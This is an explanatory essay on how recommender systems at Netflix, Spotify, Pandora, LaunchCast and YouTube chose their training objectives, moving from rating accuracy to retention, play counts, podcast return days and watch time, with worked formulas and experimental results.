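Netflix did not deploy the ensemble that won the million dollars, which blended hundreds of models. It tested some of the ensemble's new methods and judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. The ensemble's RMSE was only about 0.025 of a star lower than that of the blend already in use. Netflix had also moved on from pure rating prediction by then, so even an improvement in RMSE that was easy to implement would have mattered less to it than in 2006.

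### The case against accuracy

Amatriain calls RMSE a "proxy question", easier to evaluate than whether recommendations had improved. But Althoff (2019) still measured the quality of recommendations by RMSE in lecture slides for a machine-learning course at the University of Washington.

A recommender that fills a short list needs to put the right films at the top, but a model can predict ratings with low error and still get the order wrong. Suppose somebody would give one film 4 stars and another 3. A model that predicts 3.4 and 3.5 has an RMSE of 0.55 but ranks the second film higher. A model that predicts 2.5 and 1.5 ranks the films correctly, even though its RMSE is 1.5.

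In 2006, the year the contest opened, Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan of the GroupLens project argued that the field's focus on accuracy had harmed it, because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. In 2010 Paolo Cremonesi, Roberto Turrin and Koren, from the winning team, tested how well various methods placed films that people had rated highly near the top of a list. Methods with a lower RMSE often did no better, and a plain list of the most popular films did nearly as well as some sophisticated methods.

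Netflix's engineers had a more practical complaint. In Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, the trouble with sorting by predicted rating is that it can favour films that are too niche or unfamiliar, and leave out ones that people want to watch but would not rate highly. Popularity is a good guide to what people will play, but it gives everyone the same list. Amatriain's simplest remedy is a ranking score that combines the two:

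score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

A documentary with a predicted rating of 4.6 and a popularity of 0.1 ranks above a comedy with 3.9 and 0.9 if only the rating counts. If both weights are 1 and *b* is zero, the comedy ranks first, with a score of 4.8 to the documentary's 4.7. A learning algorithm sets the weights from past behaviour, finding those that best separate the titles people chose from those they did not. The predicted rating, which had been the ranking score in the 1990s, is now one input among several.

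### Streaming and the move to retention

When Netflix sent discs by post, a star rating was the main evidence it had that somebody had watched the film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that streaming let the company record what people watched, on which device, at what time, how intensively, where on the screen they had found it, and which recommendations they had passed over. The recommender now had to put something appealing on the first screen or two, because Netflix's research suggested that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles.

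Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, base the launch metric on how the company earned money. All its revenue then came from monthly subscriptions, which members could easily cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt conclude that maximising revenue is roughly equivalent to maximising the value members get from the service, and that a change to the recommender should be judged mainly by whether more members stay.

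Retention was hard to use as a test metric because it was already high and few changes moved it noticeably. If half the members in a test stayed, Netflix needed about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The company therefore also looked at medium-term engagement, the time members spent viewing, which it had found correlated strongly with retention. Its A/B tests usually ran for two to six months and compared 5 to 10 variants with the existing system.

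The results of these tests sometimes contradicted intuition. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, its political drama. One list looked more relevant and included the original British series, but the other, which gave more weight to popularity, performed better with members.

Netflix sorted test results by whether a change increased use of the changed part of the service, total viewing, or retention. Sometimes only the first rose, because members watched less from other rows on the page. Less often, total viewing also rose, and less often still, retention did too. If retention rose but viewing did not, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt tended to attribute the gain to chance and repeat the test, and the gain usually disappeared. Repeating the test was sensible because retention is noisy, but it also meant that a change that led people to watch less and value the service more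 would have had to pass a second test.

Retention is weaker evidence of benefit to members than Gomez-Uribe and Hunt suggest. It depends mainly on people who are close to cancelling, so the service can get better or worse for members who would stay anyway without changing the figure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that engagement is also hard to measure. Counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, because one successful suggestion can fill several weeks of evenings, while counting distinct titles overcorrects in favour of films.

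### Eighty per cent of hours, and the effective catalogue

The 2015 paper's best-known claim is that Netflix's recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed". Search accounted for the other 20%, so the 80% covers everything members did not find by searching, presumably including the next episode of a series they had already started. It does not mean viewing would fall by 80% without recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also estimate that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than a billion dollars a year by reducing cancellations, but they do not show the calculation.

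They give more detail on how widely viewing was spread. Their measure, the effective catalogue size, starts by numbering the titles from the most watched to the least watched:

ECS = 2 × Σ (i × pᵢ) − 1

where pᵢ is the share of all hours that went to title number *i*. Imagine a service with three titles.

| Shares of viewing | Σ (i × pᵢ) | Effective catalogue size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
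| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 2.0 | 3 |

In the middle row, viewing is spread about as widely as if the service had two equally popular titles.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt compared the most popular titles with the titles that Netflix's personalised ranking put highest for each member. At the median rank of the titles people played, the effective catalogue was about four times as large with personalisation. Both figures came from members who were already using the personalised service, so the comparison was not an experiment on how personalisation affects viewing. A large effective catalogue also doesn't prove that the recommendations are good because, as they acknowledge, random suggestions might spread viewing even more evenly.

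They acknowledged that their system had a strong feedback loop and that most of Netflix's models did not account for it. They thought better algorithms and some randomness in the recommendations would help.

### Thumbs and proxy rewards

In 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. A thumb records whether somebody liked a title but not how much, so Netflix no longer collected the ratings that contestants had spent three years predicting.

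Netflix now uses thumbs and plays to calculate what it calls a reward, an approach its technology blog described in August 2024 in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*. The company wants members to stay, but a model cannot easily learn from retention directly, because members decide whether to renew only once a month, after watching many things, and the record doesn't show which of them affected the decision. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the recommender instead optimises signals such as plays and thumbs as proxies for long-term retention.

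The reward sets how much each past action counts in training. If a member gives up on a film after ten minutes, then finishes a series and gives it a thumbs up, a model trained on plays alone would treat both as equal successes. If the rewards were, for illustration, 0.1 for the film and 1.5 for the series, the series would count fifteen times as much, and the model would learn to recommend more titles like it. This brings the training loss closer to the company's goal, but people still have to choose the weights, and Netflix was still adjusting them in 2025.

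### How much the recommender adds

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates how much less people would use Netflix if it had a simpler recommender. The researchers simulated the change using a statistical model of viewers' choices. Netflix did not switch anyone to an older system.

The model covers about 2 million American members over 35 days in early 2025, with some 7,000 titles available. Each day a member plays either one title or nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits what the member has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it, with separate bonuses for more and less prominent places on the page. Because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway, the researchers isolate the effect of a recommendation by comparing members who were similar in the recommender's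 data but saw different titles. Such members saw different titles partly because the system varies what it shows in order to learn.

They checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million members each. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with their actual choices. This is good support for the model's account of small changes to the page, but the experiment did not test the much larger change of replacing the whole recommender.

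| Simulated replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a member plays anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for more of the total viewing.

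Even random recommendations would reduce this engagement by only 16%, far less than the 80% figure might suggest, because members would still search and continue series they had started. People also seem to play recommended titles in good part because they were already likely to want them. When the model compares a member who is recommended a title with an average member who is not, this prior interest accounts for 51.3% of the difference in their chances of playing it.

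The kind of personalisation Netflix used a decade earlier would recover 8 of the 12 points lost by showing everyone the most popular titles. The remaining 4 points may overstate the progress since then, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation that Netflix never ran. They think their estimates are probably too low because members would trust worse recommendations less. Most of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and Aridor had been a paid contractor.

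In the simulation, matrix factorisation is almost as concentrated as a popularity list, which casts some doubt on the 2015 claim that personalisation spread viewing widely. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor concedes that the recommenders of ten years ago may have had this problem. But the real 2015 system combined several algorithms, so the simulation does not establish how concentrated its recommendations were.

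The later study by Aridor and Chou reports an actual experiment in which Netflix kept part of a sample of 8.56 million subscribers on an old version of its recommender for 60 days in early 2025. The rest of the sample got every improvement as it came out. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days people watched something by 0.21%. Viewing also shifted slightly from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones.

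Members gave 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings in total, but they gave them to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, and they watched a slightly smaller share for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to start additional titles they cared about less, which lowered both shares. They could not determine whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than what they would have watched otherwise.

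Members watched more and liked more titles, but this does not show that they were better off. In the choice model, a member who plays nothing has chosen the "outside option", which could be a rival service, a book or sleep. Moving them to a Netflix title counts as a gain, whatever they gave up for it. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare for a related reason. Their bonus measures how much a recommendation changes what people choose, so a recommendation that tells somebody about a film they will love can produce the same bonus as one that is merely hard to overlook.

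## The music services' record: learning from plays and skips

A music service records many more choices from each customer than a film service does, because a song lasts only a few minutes and people play their favourites over and over. But few listeners rate each song, and many leave the music on while they do something else. Builders of music recommenders therefore had to decide how much a play or a skip reveals about a listener's taste.

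### Three personal radio stations

In the 2000s Pandora, Last.fm and Yahoo's LaunchCast offered listeners personal radio stations, each using a different kind of information to choose songs. Pandora, which opened in California in 2005, employed trained analysts to score songs on several hundred attributes, such as rhythm, harmony and style of singing. When a listener named a song or an artist, Pandora played songs with similar scores, and the listener could adjust the station by giving songs a thumbs up or down. Because the scores came from analysts rather than other listeners, Pandora could recommend a song that nobody had played yet. But scoring a song took an analyst 20 minutes or more, which limited how fast the catalogue could grow.

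Last.fm, founded in London in 2002, used collaborative filtering and required little effort from listeners. Its software logged the songs they played on their own computers and compared different people's logs. It counted a play after someone had heard half of a song or four minutes of it. A song skipped after ten seconds left no entry, so it looked the same as one the listener had never heard.

LaunchCast was closer to Ringo, the MIT system that asked newcomers to rate artists. Listeners could rate the current song on a five-point scale, and their ratings influenced what the station played later. Like Netflix's stars, these ratings covered only the items people chose to rate.

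### The ratings that listeners did not give

Rating predictors are usually trained only on the ratings people gave. This is safe only if the other ratings are "missing at random", which roughly means that whether somebody rates a song does not depend on the rating they would have given it. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2007) tested this assumption on LaunchCast's listeners.

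For three weeks in 2006, American listeners could follow a link in the LaunchCast player to a survey with ten songs to rate, drawn at random for each listener from a set of 1,000. Each song came with a 30-second clip. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use, so Marlin and colleagues could compare the survey ratings with the earlier ones.

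Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs listeners had chosen to rate. The difference came from which songs people rated rather than from harsher judgment, since the two ratings agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where somebody had rated the same song both ways. In the survey, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

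Marlin and colleagues then used data from 400 of these listeners to estimate the chance that LaunchCast had a rating on record, given what the rating would be. The table applies their estimates to an invented listener and 1,000 songs.

| Rating the listener would give | Chance that it is on record | Songs (invented) | Expected ratings on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4% | 500 | 7.0 |
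| 2 | 1.1% | 200 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 150 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 100 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 50 | 11.3 |

This listener would give the 1,000 songs an average of 2.0 stars, but the average of the recorded ratings is 3.4. A model that fits the recorded ratings will therefore predict ratings that are too high for most of the other songs. An ordinary offline test does not reveal the error, because the ratings held out for testing were also volunteered. The Netflix Prize had the same weakness, since contestants predicted only ratings that customers had chosen to enter.

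The figure for one-star songs is low, even though many listeners said they often rated songs they hated, probably because LaunchCast seldom played them such songs. Each percentage in the table combines the chance that a listener heard the song with the chance that they then rated it.

To measure how much this affects predictions, Marlin and colleagues trained two models on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. Both models sort listeners into groups with similar tastes, but only one accounts for the percentages in the table. Its predictions were off by 0.71 stars on average, compared with 1.21 for the other model, which ignored the missing ratings. That second model did best with a single group, which means no personalisation. Adding groups made it fit the training ratings better but predict the random ones slightly worse.

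The error of 0.71 depended on already having ratings of random songs from the 400 listeners. When the model had to estimate the percentages from the data, with only a rough guide to their values, its error was still lower than its rival's but far above 0.71. Its estimates tended to imply that almost all the missing ratings were twos. A service that wants to correct for missing ratings therefore has good reason to collect some reactions to randomly chosen songs.

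### From stars to play counts

A service that records only plays has a worse version of this problem, because it has no low ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) presented an influential solution. It used television data rather than music data, collected from about 300,000 set-top boxes and covering some 17,000 programmes over four weeks. For each household *u* and programme *i*, r is the number of times the household watched the programme, so 0.7 means it watched 70% of the programme once.

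If a factorisation model fitted only the programmes people had watched, it could predict 1 for everything and make no errors. Hu and colleagues therefore included every cell in the table, watched or unwatched, and gave each one two numbers. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence c sets how much an error in that cell matters:

c = 1 + αr

They reported good results with α = 40. Training minimises this loss:

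Σ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ (Σ |xᵤ|² + Σ |yᵢ|²)

where xᵤ and yᵢ are the lists of learned numbers for the household and the programme, and the second part penalises large numbers, as in the Netflix models. In a music service, r would be the number of plays. Suppose the model predicts a preference of 0.6 for three songs that somebody has played 0, 1 and 10 times.

| Plays | Preference | Weight | Squared error | Contribution to the loss |
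| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 0.16 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 401 | 0.16 | 64.16 |

The model's target is 1 whether a listener has played a song once or ten times. Extra plays only increase the penalty for a wrong prediction. Hu and colleagues separated preference from confidence because somebody may watch their favourite film once and a series they only quite like every week. An unplayed song has a target of 0, but the penalty for missing it is small, since the listener may not know the song exists.

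Including every cell makes the computation much larger, because the television table had about five billion cells and only 32 million were above zero. To manage this, Hu and colleagues held the programmes' lists fixed while they solved for the best household lists, then did the reverse, and repeated the cycle about ten times. Because all the empty cells have the same weight, the computer can work out their combined effect once, then correct it for the few programmes each household watched.

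In their reported tests, Hu and colleagues replaced r in the formula 1 + 40r with log(1 + r/ε), where ε is 0.00000001. They did this because some households had recorders that taped the same programme for many hours a day, which pushed r into the hundreds. With the change, ten viewings carry only about an eighth more weight than one. They also gave less weight to programmes that came on after the one a viewer had tuned in to, because the viewer might have fallen asleep. The third programme in a row counted half and the fifth almost nothing. A music service that keeps playing songs automatically has the same problem.

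In the test, each method ranked all the programmes for each household. Hu and colleagues then checked the positions of the programmes the household newly watched in the following week. The top of the list is 0%, and a random ranking would average 50%. The factorisation models in the table use 100 learned numbers for each household and each programme.

| Method | Average position of watched programmes |
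| --- | --- |
| Most popular programmes | 16.46% |
| Factorisation of the raw viewing amounts | 13.40% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Factorisation of 0/1 preferences, equal weights | 10.49% |
| Factorisation of 0/1 preferences, confidence weights | 8.56% |

The three factorisation models make predictions in the same way but have different training losses, so the large difference in their results came from the choice of loss. Factorising the raw viewing amounts did worse than simply looking for similar programmes. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the test measured how well a model predicts future viewing, whereas a recommender should find things people would otherwise have missed.

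### Learning from pairs

In *BPR*, first published in 2009, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) objected to filling the empty cells with zeros. This labels every item a user has not played as unwanted during training, but those are the items the system must later rank. A model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would predict 0 for all of them and could not rank them. In practice, the penalty on large parameter values prevents such a perfect fit.

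BPR stands for Bayesian personalised ranking. It trains on pairs, each made up of an item *i* that the user has played and an item *j* that they have not, and it tries to give the played item the higher score:

loss = −Σ ln σ(xᵤᵢ − xᵤⱼ) + λ |Θ|²

Here xᵤᵢ is the score of item *i* for user *u*, Θ stands for the model's parameters, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the played song scores 2 and the unplayed one 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, it adds 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would also add 0.31, because only the gap matters. There are far too many pairs to go through, so training samples them at random.

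Rendle and colleagues compared the two approaches on a sample of Netflix data from which they had removed the star ratings, leaving only a record of which films each customer had rated. A BPR model with 8 learned numbers per customer and per film did about as well as a model of Hu's kind with 128. The comparison favoured BPR in two ways. First, the measure was the share of pairs ranked in the right order, which BPR's loss closely approximates. This measure gives as much credit for fixing a pair at the bottom of the list as at the top, where people look. Second, without star ratings or viewing counts, Hu's method had no basis for giving some rated films more confidence than others.

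BPR also keeps the assumption that a user prefers everything they have played to everything they have not. This is wrong when a listener would prefer a band they have never heard to one they have played.

### Spotify's many models

Spotify, a Swedish streaming service that launched in 2008, factorised its listeners' play counts in much the same way as Hu and colleagues. In 2014 it bought the Echo Nest, a Massachusetts company whose software analysed recordings and what people wrote about music online. This analysis helped with new songs, which a model trained only on plays cannot recommend until people have played them. Pandora solved the same problem by having analysts describe songs by hand.

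By 2014 Spotify was combining many models, as its engineer Erik Bernhardsson described that year in the blog post *The power of ensembles*. Spotify trained separate models on playlists, play counts and listening sessions, some by least squares and others by maximum likelihood. Another model, trained on a smaller set of better data such as thumbs ratings, combined their outputs. The engineers then checked the result against a third dataset, which listed related artists.

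Bernhardsson contrasts this with the Netflix Prize, where everybody agreed to minimise RMSE. At Spotify, he writes, "we basically don't know what to optimize for". The engineers judged success by a collection of offline measures and A/B tests. His account suggests that for a time the objective depended partly on which data happened to be good enough to train on.

Discover Weekly, which Spotify launched in July 2015, gives each listener a playlist of 30 songs every Monday. To make it, Spotify looked for songs that other people had put in playlists with songs the listener already played, and left out any the listener knew. Playlists are better evidence than plays in one respect, because people group the songs in them deliberately.

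### BaRT and the use of exploration

Spotify's home page arranges recommendations as cards on shelves, and each shelf has a heading that explains why its cards were recommended. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes BaRT, a system that learned which cards and explanations to show together. BaRT is a bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, records a reward for each and gradually favours the ones that do well. Its reward was whether the user streamed the recommended item, which a model predicted from the card, the shelf and information such as the user's region, age group and recent listening.

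McInerney and colleagues explain the need for exploration with two items, each of which users click 10% of the time. If the service shows each item ten times, the chance that both get the same number of clicks is only 31.3%, and each has a 35% chance of getting none. A system that always shows the item with the best record may drop a good item after a few unlucky showings, and the item then gets no more showings in which to improve its record.

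One simple remedy, called epsilon-greedy, is to show the item with the best prediction most of the time and, with a small probability ε, choose at random from all the candidates. If there are 100 candidates and ε is 0.1, the favourite appears 90.1% of the time and each of the others 0.1%. The records still overrepresent the favourite, but the probabilities are known, so training can correct for them. Purely random recommendations would show every item 1% of the time, so training can count each showing of the favourite as 0.01 / 0.901, or about 0.011 of a showing, and each showing of another item as 0.01 / 0.001, or 10 showings.

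BaRT's random choices served the same purpose as the random songs in the LaunchCast survey, but BaRT's users had not agreed to take part in a survey. BaRT limited the risk of giving them poor recommendations by exploring only among candidates that another part of the system had already selected, so it could not discover anything outside that set.

Other companies used bandits too. *A Scalable Model for Online Contextual Music Recommendations* mentions published systems from Amazon and the French streaming service Deezer.

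Exploration improves the estimate of the reward but cannot show whether the reward is the right one. McInerney and colleagues listed this among BaRT's limitations, asking whether the reward approximated user satisfaction. Spotify's patent for BaRT, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, is less careful and gives click-through rate as an example of satisfaction.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes later podcast tests in which Spotify counted a listen after 30 seconds. With a threshold like that, an episode somebody abandons after 31 seconds counts the same as one they finish, one that leads them to follow the show for a year, or one that plays while nobody is listening.

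### Recommending for habits

Maystre and colleagues tried to include what happens after the first listen. Their starting point was that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. To recommend a show that somebody has never heard, they used this ranking score:

score = clickiness × (1 + stickiness)

Clickiness is the predicted chance that the user listens if Spotify recommends the show. Stickiness is the predicted number of days, out of the following 59, on which the user returns to it. Suppose a comedy show has a 10% chance of a listen and one expected return day, and a history show has a 5% chance and nine return days. The old system, which ranked by clickiness alone, would put the comedy first. The new score puts the history show first, because the comedy scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the history show scores 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5.

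The two parts have separate training losses. Spotify already had a clickiness model, trained with cross-entropy on whether users listened to past recommendations. Stickiness comes from a new list of numbers for each show, fitted by least squares to the return days of people who discovered the show at least 60 days earlier.

Like Netflix, Maystre and colleagues found it impractical to train directly on retention or total use, in their case because one recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of a person's behaviour. They compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Predicting a listener's returns to one show needs far less data, but it assumes that recommending a show does not change how much people listen to anything else, which Maystre and colleagues say is probably false.

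It also gives the recommendation full credit for the discovery. There was good evidence for this, since users for whom Spotify chose a show but never displayed it were about ten times less likely to discover that show.

Spotify tested the score in two experiments. In the first, it showed each user a single banner for a podcast, chosen from a short list of its own exclusive shows in 12 markets, and followed what they did for 60 days. For 37% of users, the old ranking and all versions of the new one picked the same show. Among the rest, fewer people tried the show that the new score selected, so the change would have failed a test based on first listens alone. But minutes spent on the recommended show rose by 81%, and the number of days on which people listened to it rose by 32%.

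The second experiment gives a better idea of the effect on people's overall listening. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new score to order a shelf of podcasts near the top of the home page, with tens of thousands of shows eligible.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Minutes on podcasts discovered in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

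A new show counted as a lasting discovery if a person listened to it on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The gain in listening built up over several weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it.

The 1.7% increase is much smaller than 81% because it covers all the podcasts people listened to, however they found them. It is still a substantial change from reordering one shelf. But some of the extra minutes could have replaced time spent on music, and none of the three measures records whether people kept their subscriptions. Returning to a show for weeks is better evidence that somebody likes it than a 30-second stream, though people can also keep up habits they do not much value.

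### Estimating two months from a few days

Stickiness takes two months to measure, which is a problem for new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) avoids the wait by using the early part of each listener's record. After someone tries a show, the system logs each day whether they listened to it again. The reward is the number of days they listened, out of 59, and the first few days give some indication of that total.

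The method is a Bayesian filter, which starts with an estimate based on past shows and revises it as new data arrive. From old shows, the system learns how many people usually return on each day, how the days relate to one another, and how much individual listeners vary. A simplified version treats the first week as a single number:

new estimate = usual total + C / (V + N / n) × (first-week average − usual first-week average)

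C is the covariance, or how closely the first-week average and the 59-day total move together across past shows. V is the variance of the first-week average between shows, N is the variance between individual listeners, and *n* is the number of people who have tried the new show.

Suppose listeners usually return on 1 day in the first week and 6 days overall, with C = 0.8, V = 0.16 and N = 4. A new show's first 100 listeners return on an average of 1.5 days in that week. The multiplier is 0.8 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 4, so the estimate rises from 6 days to 8. With only 10 listeners, the multiplier would be about 1.4 and the estimate 6.7 days, because such a small group could easily be unrepresentative.

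The filter also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and the bandit uses this to decide what to explore. With Thompson sampling, it draws a random value from the range of plausible rewards for each show and recommends the show with the highest value. A new show with a wide range is sometimes recommended and gets more listeners, while a show that is almost certainly poor hardly ever is. This wastes fewer recommendations than epsilon-greedy, which explores by choosing among all the shows with equal probability, however badly they have done.

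On Spotify's past data, McDonald and colleagues could predict the full reward accurately after only a few days. Their bandit found good shows much faster than one that waited for the full reward, and did better than one that relied on short-term signals alone. The approach assumes that new shows resemble old ones. A daily programme about an election might have an excellent first week and no listeners two months later, and the filter would overestimate its full reward unless the past data included similar shows.

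Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) extended the work in a paper also called *Impatient Bandits*. They report that these early estimates are now a core part of the system that recommends audio to hundreds of millions of Spotify users. They also report a significant benefit in an A/B test that compared recommenders with and without the early estimates. This result supports using the estimates, but it doesn't show whether the bandit's exploration helps.

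### Recommending from a written request

Spotify's researchers have also worked on generative recommenders, large sequence models that output recommendations directly. *Text2Tracks* (Palumbo et al., 2025) describes one that takes a typed request, such as old songs for slow dancing, and produces the identifiers of suitable tracks. The model learned from playlists paired with text descriptions, and its training objective was to produce the identifiers of tracks that belonged with each description.

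This objective targets relevance to a request, while BaRT's targeted streaming and Maystre's targeted return days. Palumbo and colleagues evaluated the model offline on playlists. It did better when similar tracks had similar identifiers than when it had to write out song titles. A track counted as correct only if it was on the matching playlist, so a good song that the playlist's maker had left out or never heard counted as a mistake.

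## The video and feed record: from clicks to watch time to weighted formulas

YouTube's engineers had poorer data than Netflix's or Spotify's. Anyone could upload a video, often with a vague title and no useful description. Most videos lasted less than ten minutes, and many were popular for only a few days. A click on a free three-minute clip is also much weaker evidence of interest than a film rental.

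*The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson et al., 2010) describes how the site chose videos for its home page. The system counted how often people watched two videos in the same session and, in the simplest version, divided by the popularity of both:

relatedness = cᵢⱼ / (cᵢ × cⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of sessions that included both videos, and cᵢ and cⱼ are the numbers that included each one. The division corrects for overall popularity, and counts of joint purchases require the same correction. The system then collected videos related to those a user had watched, liked or saved, and ranked them by quality and fit with the user's tastes. Finally, it removed some that were too similar to each other.

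The engineers compared versions in live tests. They measured click-through rate, "long" click-through rate (which counted only clicks after which the user watched a substantial part of the video), session length, the time until a user's first long watch, and the share of users for whom the system had any recommendations. Recommendations chosen by co-viewing had about twice the click-through rate of a list of the most viewed videos. Recommendations produced about 60% of video clicks on the home page.

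### A system that maximised views

In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system designed to maximise the number of views. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director responsible for it, told the magazine Businessworld that views went up a lot and the team was very happy. Apparently, YouTube also changed how it ranked suggested videos that August. In a message reproduced on the blog Will Video for Food, a staff member called this the most significant change to suggested videos in some time. He said the new ranking favoured videos with high engagement, measured "primarily" by click-through rate, with time spent watching among the other factors.

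The team then looked at whole sessions and found that some with many views seemed to be the worst for viewers. Goodrow's example is a user who searched for a boxing match. The top result had a compelling thumbnail but showed someone talking about the fight. The user clicked on four videos before finding the match, and the system counted every failed attempt as a view. The system could therefore increase its objective by making it harder for people to find what they wanted. A bug at Bing had similarly raised queries per user by making the results worse, but YouTube's problem was more serious because its system was learning to produce the failure.

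### The change of 2012, step by step

In September 2011, Goodrow had e-mailed YouTube's leaders to propose a different goal. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the e-mail's opening from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time".

Suggested videos changed first, in March 2012. The announcement, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. YouTube would still look at clicks, but time watched would become the main signal. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) dates the switch to March 15 and reports that views fell by about 20% in one day. Some creators phoned Goodrow to say YouTube must be broken. One,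 whose videos Goodrow described as misleading, told him he had given up his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

In August YouTube explained the change in a blog post. Ranking designed to drive views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with cleavage in their thumbnails, rather than videos that kept people watching. The company now wanted its suggestions to increase viewing of the next video and those after it. In October it extended the change to search, reporting that experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching".

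Accounts differ on whether total viewing rose. YouTube's August post claims an immediate increase across the site. Softpedia (2012) reported in May that total time had fallen along with views, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fall by 20%, people have to watch each video for 25% longer to keep the total the same, and Softpedia's figures show an increase of only 17%. But those figures cover a different period from the one-day fall, and Softpedia seems to have inferred the drop in total time from the drop in views. YouTube had the actual totals, so its account is more likely to be right, though it had an interest in presenting the change as a success.

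YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Longer viewing was also good for business, since it meant people saw more advertisements.

The August post also warned creators against trying to exploit the new ranking. Some had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube said that shorter videos would get no special advantage, and that padding might fail because viewers would leave. Padding could still raise watch time, though. Suppose 10% of people click on a four-minute video and watch all of it, which gives 0.4 minutes of watch time per showing. If the creator stretches it to ten minutes and viewers now leave halfway through, the figure rises to 0.5. YouTube's advice holds if padding makes enough people leave or shortens the rest of their session.

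In the autumn of 2012 YouTube made watch time a company goal. Efrati reports in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that its chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, equal to about 20% of the time people spent watching television. In August 2012 YouTube had reported just over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow nearly eightfold. Goodrow announced in *You know what’s cool?* in February 2017 that the site had reached a billion hours a day in 2016.

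### How a click becomes minutes

The ranking model in YouTube's two-stage system, introduced in a 2016 paper by Covington et al., predicts the average number of minutes people will watch each time a video is shown. Most showings produce no watch time because nobody clicks. To handle this, YouTube used a modified form of logistic regression, which normally predicts the chance of a yes-or-no event such as a click. In training, each clicked showing counts in proportion to the minutes watched, and each unclicked showing counts once.

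Take the simplest possible model, which predicts the same probability *p* for every showing. There are *N* showings and *k* clicks, and Tᵢ is the time watched after click *i*. The training loss is:

loss = −Σ Tᵢ ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

The sum covers the clicked showings. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the value with the lowest loss:

p / (1 − p) = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

The left side is the odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The right side is total watch time divided by the number of unclicked showings. The average watch time per showing is Σ Tᵢ / N, so the odds can also be written as:

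odds = average watch time × 1 / (1 − k / N)

If few showings lead to clicks, *k / N* is small and the last factor is close to 1. With 1,000 showings, 50 clicks and 200 minutes watched, the odds are 200 / 950, or 0.21, while the true average is 200 / 1,000, or 0.20. YouTube's actual model is a neural network that predicts different odds for each user and video. Its output is the logarithm of the odds, so when ranking videos the system raises *e* to that output to estimate watch time in minutes.

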